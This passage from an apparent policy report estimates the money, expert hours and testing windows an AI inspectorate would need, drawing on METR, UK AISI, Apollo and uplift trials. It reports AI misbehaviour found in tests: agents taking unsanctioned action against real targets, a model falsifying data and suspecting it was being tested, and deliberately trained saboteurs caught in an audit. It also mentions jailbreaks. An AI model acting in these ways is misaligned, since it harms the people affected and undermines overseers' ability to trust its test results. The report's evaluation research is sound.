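METR did publish costs for a different experiment, in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. From interviews with two leading contributors, METR (2026) estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then spent more than $10,000 on six long agent runs. Agents matched or beat people on smaller budgets, and people did better on budgets above a threshold that ranged from $0 to $3,000, depending on the model.

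In most of these runs, 70% to 90% of the money went on GPUs for the agents' experiments. METR thinks its set-up was probably inefficient, but an inspectorate testing whether models can do AI research would still need a hardware budget, and cheaper tokens would reduce its bill only slightly. It would also need money for checking results. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress during their runs, but the gains disappeared when METR measured the final versions of their work again.

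### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Testers can make question-and-answer tests much cheaper by using a well-chosen sample of the questions. Perlitz and colleagues found that they could cut the computing needed for HELM, a large set of such tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. tinyBenchmarks reduced a test of 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. These cuts work because most questions add little information about how models differ. Nearly every model gets the easy ones right, and questions on the same subject tend to produce the same ranking.

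Agent tests have fewer tasks, and each one requires a long attempt that may give a different result when repeated, so the overall score quickly becomes less certain as tasks are dropped. The best method so far keeps only tasks that agents have solved between 30% and 70% of the time, and it cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Applied to HAL with eight repeats, it would lower the bill from $320,000 to between $91,000 and $160,000. Tests in which the agent has to train a model offer almost no savings, because the testers are paying for the training itself.

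Even this method may not suit an inspectorate. It preserves the ranking of models, whereas an inspectorate has to decide whether one model has crossed a danger threshold. It also discards the tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve, and a success on one of them could be the most important result of the evaluation.

Stopping repeated runs early is more promising. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that ends them once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. According to UK AISI's *Optimal stopping*, it saved 57% to 97% of planned runs on public tests such as MATH and GPQA Diamond. Those tests consist of questions, so the savings on long agent tasks may be smaller. The tool requires more data when a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, since stopping too soon could miss a rare success. An inspectorate would therefore save least when testing for dangerous abilities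 that models are only beginning to show.

### A bill at current prices

GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Input makes up nearly all of an agent's token use because the scaffold sends the model the history of its work so far at each step. Attempts at SWE-Marathon, a 2026 test of large programming projects, used an average of 31 million tokens, and the longest used 877 million, according to ZenML (2026). About 99.5% of the tokens in that longest attempt came from the model rereading its own history (*AI Coding Agents Run a Marathon, and Fewer Than One in Three Finish*, 2026).

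Developers can store this history and charge less for reusing it. OpenAI charges $1 per million tokens for reused input, a tenth of the normal rate, but $12.50 per million to store new input. The table shows the cost of an attempt that uses 100 million tokens, assuming 95 million are reused input, 4 million new input and 1 million output.

| | No discount | Discount for reused input |
|---|---|---|
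| Reused input, 95 million tokens | $950 | $95 |
| New input, 4 million tokens | $40 | $50 |
| Output, 1 million tokens | $50 | $50 |
| One attempt | $1,040 | $195 |
| Ten attempts at one task | $10,400 | $1,950 |
| Ten attempts at each of ten tasks | $104,000 | $19,500 |

The discount cuts the bill by more than 80%. At $150 an hour, the rate METR uses for skilled labour, the discounted bill of $19,500 would pay for 130 hours of an expert's time, or about three and a half weeks. Without the discount, the same test would cost as much as nearly 700 hours of that time. The scaffold has to be written with these prices in mind, because OpenAI doubles its input prices for any request with more than 272,000 input tokens. McFadyen and colleagues had the model summarise its history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens, which would keep requests below OpenAI's threshold.

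The total also depends on the model. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list puts the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.40 for reused input, which would reduce the discounted bill for ten tasks to $11,800. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers through a restricted access programme, costs twice as much as GPT-6 Astra. An inspectorate that needed it for cyberattack tests would pay $39,000.

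Models with the same list price can also cost different amounts to run. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both launched at $10 and $50, but Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, found that Astra matched Fable's overall score at about 40% of the cost per task. An inspectorate can't budget from a price list alone, because it won't know how many tokens a new model uses until it has run some tests.

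Discounted slow service can be too slow for agent tests with deadlines. OpenAI takes 30% off GPT-6.2 Astra for certain requests if the customer can wait up to two hours for each response. If each step sends about 100,000 tokens, an attempt of 100 million tokens takes about 1,000 steps. At two hours a step, the attempt would last 83 days.

Longer tasks could make inference a major expense again. MirrorCode's public ranking uses 30 tasks with three attempts at each and a limit of 10 billion tokens per attempt, according to Adamczewski, Owen and Rein. If GPT-6 Astra used every token allowed, the discounted bill for that one model would be about $1.8 million. Attempts rarely come near such a limit, but an inspectorate would need money in reserve in case some did.

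Token prices are falling, though perhaps not fast enough to offset the growing length of tests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than for Fable 5.1. UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. If token use grows in proportion, prices would have to fall by more than 80% a year to keep the cost of testing the hardest tasks level. They would not have to fall as much where newer models solve tasks with fewer tokens, as they already do for some tasks.

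### Costs outside the bill

Token bills exclude the cost of the staff who run the tests. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation of how long a task a model can complete involves about 1,000 runs. In theory these take about a day, but setup, restarts, repairs and human review usually extend the process to at least one to two weeks. Token bills also exclude the cost of building the tasks, which can be far higher than the cost of running them.

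Secure hosting is another expense. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents under test at UK AISI took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October, AISI published an account of security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. An inspectorate would have to pay for its isolated environments, and for its GPUs if it hosted models' weights itself, even in months when it tested nothing.

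Developers may give testers free or discounted access, in which case a public institute's accounts would understate how much computing its tests use. An unreleased model may not have a list price. The founding agreement for an inspectorate could require each developer to supply the tokens for testing its own models. In the worked example, this would be 10 billion tokens, a small burden for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The agreement would need to fix the amount in advance or let the inspectorate set it, because a developer that controls the number of tokens can also limit how much of its model's ability the tests reveal.

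## Expert hours in human baselines and uplift trials

Human baselines make test scores interpretable, but they require paying people to do the tasks. Uplift trials, which compare what people achieve with and without a model's help, also need participants. Most of the hours for both come from contractors, students and outside experts, who aren't included in an institute's headcount.

### Paying professionals to do the tasks

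METR published RE-Bench in 2024 to compare AI agents with human experts at AI research. Its seven tasks include speeding up a training script and repairing a scrambled model, and each attempt is limited to eight hours. Experts made 71 attempts, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, which comes to at most 568 hours. At $2.50 an hour per GPU, the computing for those attempts would have cost less than $9,000.

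METR's next project needed far more human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The project used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. About 250 of these were at tasks that take seconds, so nearly all the time went into the other 558, which include RE-Bench attempts. Only 286 of the 558 succeeded. METR takes the length of most tasks from successful attempts alone, so it needed almost nine hours of paid work for each success.

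The contractors had about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for success and speed. Kwa and colleagues think this pay scheme encouraged some people to guess, or to give up early and move on to tasks where they could earn more. Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeed. METR's David Rein told Filan (2026), in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that using the failures well would require more people per task.

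Results also depend on who takes part. When METR had contractors fix problems in its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. An inspectorate would have to decide which group a real attacker resembles, and measuring both would cost more.

### Why long tasks cost so much to time

Timing ten people on a 40-hour task takes 400 paid hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR pays its contractors at least $50 an hour. The table shows the cost at $50 an hour and at METR's $150 rate for skilled labour. The 20-hour row corresponds to The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated network attack.

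| Task length | Hours for ten people | Cost at $50 an hour | Cost at $150 an hour | Hours for 20 such tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 80 | $4,000 | $12,000 | 1,600 |
| 20 hours | 200 | $10,000 | $30,000 | 4,000 |
| 40 hours | 400 | $20,000 | $60,000 | 8,000 |
| 160 hours | 1,600 | $80,000 | $240,000 | 32,000 |

At 1,760 working hours a year, ten attempts at each of twenty 160-hour tasks would take 18 full-time equivalents and cost between $1.6 million and $4.8 million. If only half the attempts succeeded, as in METR's suite, timing ten successful attempts per task would cost twice as much.

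An inspectorate might not find enough experts even if it could afford them. Lee doubts that METR could recruit many experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, because they would have to leave their jobs. The tasks are also quickly getting longer. According to METR's newer figures, time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, which is nearly sevenfold growth a year. The cost of timing people on the hardest tasks would rise at the same rate, and wages, unlike token prices, are not falling.

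METR mostly estimates how long people would take on its longest tasks instead of measuring it. METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31, compared with six of the earlier 14. The larger suite made the results more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the uncertainty range fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR calculates that range by resampling tasks and model runs, so it does not reflect errors in the estimated human times.

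Those errors could matter a good deal. A METR researcher told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a software test for which annotators estimated the task lengths. Time horizons appeared to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the annotators underestimated how long the easiest tasks take, which would exaggerate the growth.

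In its NanoGPT experiment, METR compared the contributors' account of the human effort with an estimate by Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder. The two roughly agreed, though METR considers the figure very uncertain. An inspectorate could time people on a few long tasks and use the results to check estimates for the rest. Timing three people on each of five 40-hour tasks would take 600 hours, or about four months of one person's work.

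### Three uplift trials in biology and weapons planning

A human baseline shows how a model compares with a person working alone. For biological weapons, governments mainly want to know whether a model would help an untrained person do something they could not otherwise do, and finding out requires a trial with human participants.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, and the other 77 people could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.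 They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They received equipment and goals but no instructions, and assessors judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the three core tasks of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a combined analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

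Participants attended 37 sessions on average, so together they spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory. METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, puts its cost at $1.9 million and its staffing at four people for more than a year. That is about $84 per participant-hour. The team also relied on an outside statistician, a three-member committee that reviewed attendance, and an advisory board on biosecurity and ethics. Inference cost little. The heaviest user consumed 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks, which would cost at most $70 at GPT-6 Astra's list prices.

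Despite this work, the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. By a similar calculation, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. If they attended at the same rate, those 700 participants would spend 104,000 hours in the laboratory, or 59 full-time equivalents.

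Written exercises need fewer hours. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) tested an unreleased model with 527 non-experts, who wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used the internet, some used the model, and others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. The model's help met the study's threshold for a material improvement only in the radiological scenarios. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and in a second test the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

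Much of the work in that trial was grading. Participants produced about 700 plans, and 67 experts graded each plan four to six times without knowing whether a model had helped, an average of roughly 40 to 60 gradings per expert. Recruitment was also laborious. The organisers invited more than 7,000 people and checked over 2,000 registrations by hand. Gupta and colleagues describe the reliance on human experts as a significant constraint on cost and scale.

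*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, describes a smaller trial run entirely on computers. In it, 57 novices worked on biology problems that took up to 13 hours. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them. For written problems like these, an inspectorate could often learn more by running the model than by recruiting people to use it.

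The next table estimates the working time and pay in the studies, assuming rates of $50 to $150 an hour for professionals attempting tasks, $20 for novices, and $150 for graders and trial staff. The estimates for Gupta and colleagues also assume eight-hour planning days and one hour per grading. The estimates for Zhang and colleagues assume that ten of the novices worked full time for two months and the other 47 spent 13 hours each.

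| Study and people | Hours | Full-time equivalents | Cost of their time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, experts | up to 568 | 0.3 | $28,000 to $85,000 |
| Kwa and colleagues, all attempts | 2,529 | 1.4 | $126,000 to $379,000 |
| Hong and colleagues, novices | 22,600 | 12.9 | $453,000 |
| Hong and colleagues, team of four for a year | 7,040 | 4.0 | $1.06 million |
| Zhang and colleagues, novices | 3,500 | 2.0 | $71,000 |
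| Gupta and colleagues, non-experts | 5,700 | 3.2 | $113,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues, graders | 2,800 to 4,300 | 1.6 to 2.4 | $425,000 to $638,000 |

### Hours per task and hours per model

Testers can reuse a task's human baseline for every model. In METR's method, people set the length of each task once, and each new model then typically makes eight attempts at it (METR (2026)). METR estimated time horizons for 33 models with its original suite, so the 2,529 baseline hours come to about 77 per model, or $3,800 at $50 an hour. Baselines are therefore a modest expense as long as the tasks stay useful for many models.

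Much less of an uplift trial can be reused. The AI group accounted for about 11,400 of the laboratory trial's 22,600 hours, and a trial of newer models would have to repeat all 11,400. The internet group's 11,200 hours could in principle be reused, but the comparison is reliable only if people are randomly assigned to use the model, and people recruited a year later may differ in skill and in how well they use AI. About half of the plans in the Amazon trial involved the model. Testing another model the same way would take at least 4,200 hours of writing and grading, even if the plans written without AI could be reused as the comparison group. For ten models a year, that is 24 full-time equivalents.

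Comparison groups may also become harder to recruit. In METR's trial of how much AI speeds up software developers, some developers refused to take part or withheld work that they expected AI to speed up, so the results probably understated the benefit (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). METR now considers the design unreliable.

METR points out that adding another model to a trial is cheap once the participants are in place. This is true if every participant can use any of the models, as in the laboratory trial, but the result then applies to the models as a group. An inspectorate would need ten AI groups and a comparison group to reach a separate finding on each of ten models. At 76 people per group, the participants would spend about 124,000 hours in the laboratory, or 70 full-time equivalents.

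### Trials and release dates

A team of four could run about one trial like the laboratory trial each year, but an inspectorate could not run one for every release. According to METR, developers usually have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. Participants got access to GPT-5 about six weeks after the start, and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

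The Amazon trial shows that a large study can take place before release if participants only have to write plans. But nobody carries the plans out, so the result depends on experts' judgment of what would work, and that judgment can be wrong. Before the laboratory trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the share that did.

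METR proposes running a trial about every six months to check cheaper tests. Testers would run the cheaper tests on every new model, including those in the trials, and compare the scores with how much the models in the trials helped people. If a new model scored about the same as one from a recent trial, testers could rely on that trial's result, while a much higher score would be a reason to run another. At $1.9 million each, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million, a quarter of CAISI's budget. They would occupy eight staff if each trial took a team of four a full year, though METR expects preparation to become faster with experience. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the nonprofit behind the laboratory trial, commits to repeating it.

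The biology results show why cheap computer-based tests need checking against laboratory trials. Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit on computer-based problems, but Hong and colleagues, who tested several of the same models, detected no significant benefit across the core laboratory tasks. An inspectorate that had only the computer-based results could have greatly overestimated the danger in a laboratory. However, one trial provides only one point of comparison, and the relationship between computer-based and laboratory results may not hold for much stronger models.

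A trial may cost no more than the tests it would check. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, cost $0.4 million to create, and that LAB-Bench, a broader biology test, cost $2.9 million. Testers can cheaply rerun these on each new model, though models now overtake experts on most such tests within months.

METR limits its proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. If a trial reveals a danger after release, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights people have already downloaded. For open-weight models, an inspectorate would have to decide before release, using cheap tests, earlier trials and perhaps a short written exercise.

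METR sees a shortage of talented staff, especially people who can run the operations, as a bigger obstacle than money to running more trials. An inspectorate running its own trials would therefore have to hire AI specialists and also people to manage laboratories, recruit participants and get ethical approval. Some important questions, such as whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons, would be even harder to study, because experts are harder to recruit than novices and success is harder to define.

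## Developers' outside testers and the time they are given

AI developers need many of the same scarce experts that an inspectorate would need, and they mostly bring them in for a few days or weeks before each release. Developers' system cards, the safety reports published with new models, describe these outside testers and sometimes give the time they had. Time affects staffing as much as the amount of work does, because an inspectorate with a week to test a model needs far more people than one with a month to do the same tests.

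### Who the testers are

Some testers are individual experts on short contracts who know things few AI specialists do. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement to test whether GPT-5 would help someone plan a violent attack. They talked to GPT-5 and an older model side by side without knowing which was which, and judged GPT-5 safer about 65% of the time.

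Specialist firms bring their own tests and software. Irregular, a security company, has models try to break into current commercial software and devices. Gray Swan has a collection of attacks that hide harmful instructions in material an AI agent will read. Non-profits and research organisations tend to concentrate on one kind of danger. SecureBio, for example, studies biological risks, and Apollo Research studies deception and sabotage.

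Government institutes can test more aspects of a model. UK AISI tested GPT-5.6's skill at cyberattacks, whether it would sabotage safety research, how easily monitors could follow its reasoning, and its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Microsoft, an OpenAI business partner, assigned more than 70 of its own security and safety experts to test GPT-5 for several weeks.

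### Head counts and hours

Developers publish the number of testers more often than the hours they worked. OpenAI used more than 100 outside red teamers for GPT-4o in 2024. For GPT-5, OpenAI reports using more than 400, who worked more than 5,000 hours in all. That is an average of about 12.5 hours per tester, and in total about 2.8 full-time equivalents at 1,760 hours a year. At $150 an hour, their time would have cost about $750,000.

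A head count alone can be misleading about how much time testers spent. Seventy Microsoft experts working full time for three weeks would have put in 8,400 hours, well above the total OpenAI gave for all 400 testers. Either OpenAI left Microsoft's work out of that total, or most of the 70 spent only part of their time on GPT-5.

Four private red-teaming firms tested GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month, starting on June 3, 2026. UK AISI, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular and METR ran separate evaluations, though METR did not consider its main result reliable. This is not enough information to work out a staffing figure, because the total depends on how many people each organization assigned. Two full-time people at each of the four firms would have worked about 1,700 hours in total by July 9, when the card came out, and twenty at each would have worked about 17,000.

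According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), four private firms tested the model's safeguards, and UK AISI, Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio evaluated the model. OpenAI also held a two-day workshop where 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists helped it decide which biological threats to test for. At eight hours a day each, their time comes to 400 hours, or about 0.2 full-time equivalents.

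Even where hours are known, they are a poor measure of how thorough the testing was. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its work on GPT-5.6, and often developed them within hours. A universal jailbreak is a method of getting past a model's safeguards that works for many forbidden requests. The four firms spent over a month looking for the same kind of weakness, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with everything they found before launch.

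UK AISI worked quickly partly because it had unusually good access. Its testers could read OpenAI's exact policy wording and the reasoning of the model that screens responses, and they saw immediately how the filters had classified each attempt. An inspectorate that negotiated similar access would need fewer hours for the same work.

### Testing windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing windows that developers and testers have disclosed, with quotations from system cards and testers' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it. Many developers disclose no window, so these cases may not be typical. The last three rows of the table come from OpenAI's system cards and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

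| Model and release date | Tester | Window |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | three working days |
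| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | one week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | four private firms | more than a month |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | three days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 15 working days to final report |

Most of these windows are much shorter than the official guidance. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The two periods are nearly the same length, since 20 business days is 28 calendar days, but the EU figure is a minimum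 for an adequate test and the US figure is the most time the government would get.

Of the capability evaluations in the table, METR's work on GPT-5 came closest to the EU figure. METR received its first version of the model on July 10, 2025, and gave preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7.

Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that the experiments it needed would take a long time to develop, according to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by miclchen. Apollo received one version of the model on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26, and Anthropic released it on February 5 without Apollo's assessment. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. A volunteer tester can decline to reach a conclusion, but an inspectorate with the power to block a release would have to delay the model or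 let it through without a proper test.

In September, Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, and for two of them it had fast access and could see the model's reasoning. This time it did report results. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in another 20,000 runs where the prompts explained what harm false data would do. But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned, the model wrote that it might be in a test. OpenAI reports that, because of this and the short testing time, Apollo does not consider the low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence about how the model would normally act.

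This case bears on whether automation can replace staff. Software let Apollo complete 30,000 runs in three days, far more than people could have done by hand. But Apollo would probably have needed new experiments, and people with time to design them, to find out whether the model behaved well only because it suspected a test.

Three weeks can be enough to find a problem and check the repair. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on Monday, October 26, 2026, and delivered preliminary findings that Friday. It found that a version OpenAI had supplied without biological filters refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading DNA-order screening. Earlier models had refused all of them even without the filters. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release.

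But SecureBio received the updated launch candidates on November 6, so it had them for only one week. A developer could meet a 20-day rule by handing over an early version and then changing the model near the end. An inspectorate's founding agreement would need to set a minimum testing period for the version the developer intends to release.

Some of the testers' work continues after any testing window closes. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI was still investigating why the model had attacked forbidden targets in simulated cyber tests. The model had often suspected that the targets were simulated, and UK AISI did not yet know how much this had influenced its behavior. On December 1, almost three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, UK AISI published results for it and two other models on Zero Energy, a new simulated company network with no planted way in (AISI's *Cyber Testing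 of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026)).

### How many people a short window requires

The number of people an evaluation needs at once is the total hours of work divided by the hours each person can work before the deadline. Suppose a full evaluation takes 2,000 expert hours, slightly more than one full-time employee works in a year. One person can work 160 hours in 20 working days, so the evaluation needs 13 people. In five working days one person can work 40 hours, so the same evaluation needs 50 people.

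| Window | Hours per person | People for one model | People for two models at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 working days | 160 | 13 | 25 |
| 15 working days | 120 | 17 | 34 |
| 5 working days | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 working days | 24 | 84 | 167 |

Ten such evaluations a year would take 20,000 hours, or 11.4 full-time equivalents. If each evaluation had a 20-day window and the windows never overlapped, 13 people could do all ten in 200 of the year's roughly 220 working days. With five-day windows, the inspectorate would need 50 people, who would spend only 50 days a year testing models under a deadline. At $150 an hour, the team of 13 would cost $3.4 million a year and the team of 50 would cost $13.2 million.

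The larger team could build tests between releases. Its 50 members would have 170 other working days each, or 68,000 hours in all, which is enough to build 17 test suites at the 4,000 hours each assumed in the earlier worked example. An inspectorate that has to build most of its own tests might therefore need a staff this large anyway. Staff can do both jobs only if they are good at building tests as well as running them, and if they can put a half-finished suite aside ten times a year.

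Dividing hours by days also underestimates the staff needed for short windows, because some steps have to wait for others. METR's one-day batch of runs, for example, usually takes one to two weeks. Suppose testers have five days to do 2,000 hours of work, but only five people can do useful work during the first two days, while they connect the model and repair the test environments. They complete 80 hours, so finishing the remaining 1,920 hours in three days takes 80 people.

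An inspectorate could lower its peak staffing by moving work outside the testing window. Testers can prepare environments before the model arrives and write the longer report after the decision. If 500 of the 2,000 hours could move, a five-day evaluation would need 38 people instead of 50. Automation would have a larger effect if agents could do most of the work on each model. Cutting 2,000 hours to 400, the same proportion as in the earlier worked example, would reduce the five-day team to ten.

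Two developers may also release models in the same week. The inspectorate would then need 100 people for five-day windows or 25 for 20-day windows. If ten releases fell at random over a year, the chance of at least two coming in the same week would be about 60%. Testing periods have already overlapped. METR had not yet given its preliminary findings on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max when UK AISI began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on November 13, 2025.

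Longer windows overlap more often. If ten four-week windows opened at random times during a year, two or more would be open at once for about nine weeks. A team of 13 would be too small during those weeks, but 25 people could test two models at once, which is still half the number needed to test a single model in five days. The length of the window therefore affects staffing more than overlaps do. An inspectorate with legal powers could also ask one developer to wait, though that developer would complain that its rival had gained an advantage.

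### Why a network is cheap to hold

Developers call on a network of outside testers when they have a model ready, so they don't need to keep a large permanent team. Between releases, the testers work for other clients or in their own professions. At $150 an hour, employing all 400 of GPT-5's outside testers full time would have cost more than $100 million a year, compared with $750,000 for the hours they worked. Three full-time OpenAI employees could have covered those hours, but they could not have known as much about virology, policing, military planning and computer security as 400 specialists.

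The network costs even less when the same testers return. They already know the developer's rules, its safeguards and the form in which it wants findings. OpenAI notes that engagements "are not starting from scratch for each new model". The average GPT-5 tester worked only 12.5 hours, and a day of training would have used up most of that time.

Staff still have to recruit the testers, check their backgrounds, brief them and sort through their reports. If this took three staff hours per tester, a network of 400 would need another 1,200 hours, almost a quarter of the time the testers spent on GPT-5. Sorting can be a large part of the job. Two outside groups spent two weeks attacking GPT-5 with hidden instructions and reported 47 findings, of which only 10 were notable.

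Returning testers may also become less useful as developers learn their methods. OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks that testers found in earlier ones. The four private firms that tested GPT-6 Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's other tests indicated that the safeguards had improved, but the firms may also have been using techniques that OpenAI had already learned to stop. An inspectorate would want some new testers in each round, even though they take longer to start.

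A network of outside testers is least dependable when several clients need it at once. Apollo and UK AISI test models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if both companies released models in the same week, they would compete for the same testers. An inspectorate could pay organisations to reserve staff for it, but it would then be paying for some idle time, a cost that using a network is supposed to avoid.

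### What an inspectorate could copy

Conflicts of interest would make the specialist firms the hardest to use. A firm that hopes to keep a developer as a client has a reason to avoid an embarrassing finding, even if the inspectorate pays for the test. The inspectorate could exclude anyone who had recently worked for the developer, but it would lose the testers who know the system best. It could instead have each firm test only models from companies that are not its clients, but those companies would be rivals of the firm's clients and might suspect it of being too harsh or of passing on their secrets. Partners with a financial stake would be even less suitable. Microsoft, which supplied the 70 experts for GPT-5, is OpenAI's largest investor, as miclchen points out.

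An inspectorate could more easily adapt SecureBio's arrangement. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability, but SecureBio kept control of its methods and published its own account of the results. The inspectorate could require the same independence in its contracts and pay the evaluators itself.

The need for secrecy limits how many people can take part. If hundreds of part-time contractors had access to a model without safeguards, each one would add to the risk of misuse or theft. Test results can also be dangerous. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, which Irregular is now reporting to the products' makers. Any tester who learned of such a flaw before it was fixed could sell it or pass it to a government.

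This risk would be greater in a body with staff from several states. OpenAI could choose testers with backgrounds in intelligence and defence for its testing on violent attacks. But people with those backgrounds often owe secrecy to their own governments, and in an international body, a state might refuse to let a rival's former intelligence officers examine its companies' most capable models. The draft treaty's limits on sharing models between states would also be hard to enforce if testers returned to jobs at home after two weeks.

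National institutes could supply people who already have security clearance and experience with unreleased models. But each institute answers to its own government, which could recall the staff or restrict their work during a dispute. The inspectorate would also have to mix nationalities on each team if it wanted other states to trust the findings.

An inspectorate could give individual outside experts a larger role in testing ordinary versions of models, with the safeguards on. These experts would be easier to recruit from many countries, because they would see little more than a customer does. Permanent staff and people on long secondments would do most of the work on versions without safeguards. If they had to supply 1,000 hours of a 2,000-hour evaluation, the inspectorate would need 25 of them for a five-day window or seven for a 20-day window.

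## Automated testers compared with human experts

Automated testers could help an inspectorate cope with short testing windows, because it can run thousands of them at once. In studies from 2025 and 2026 that compared them with people, they usually examined far more, but a person often had to pick out the results that mattered.

### Searching for hidden behavior

Anthropic's Petri is an AI agent that tests another model in invented situations, playing the user and simulating the results of any tools. A second model then scores each transcript for concerning behavior. Anthropic began using agents like this because there were too many behaviors for researchers to test by hand.

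Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a blind test of Petri on three models they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to identify the saboteurs and classified all five models correctly. Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

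Petri had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it left out the evidence when it summarised thousands of them, many of which showed minor misbehavior of other kinds. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those with high scores for merely bizarre behavior.

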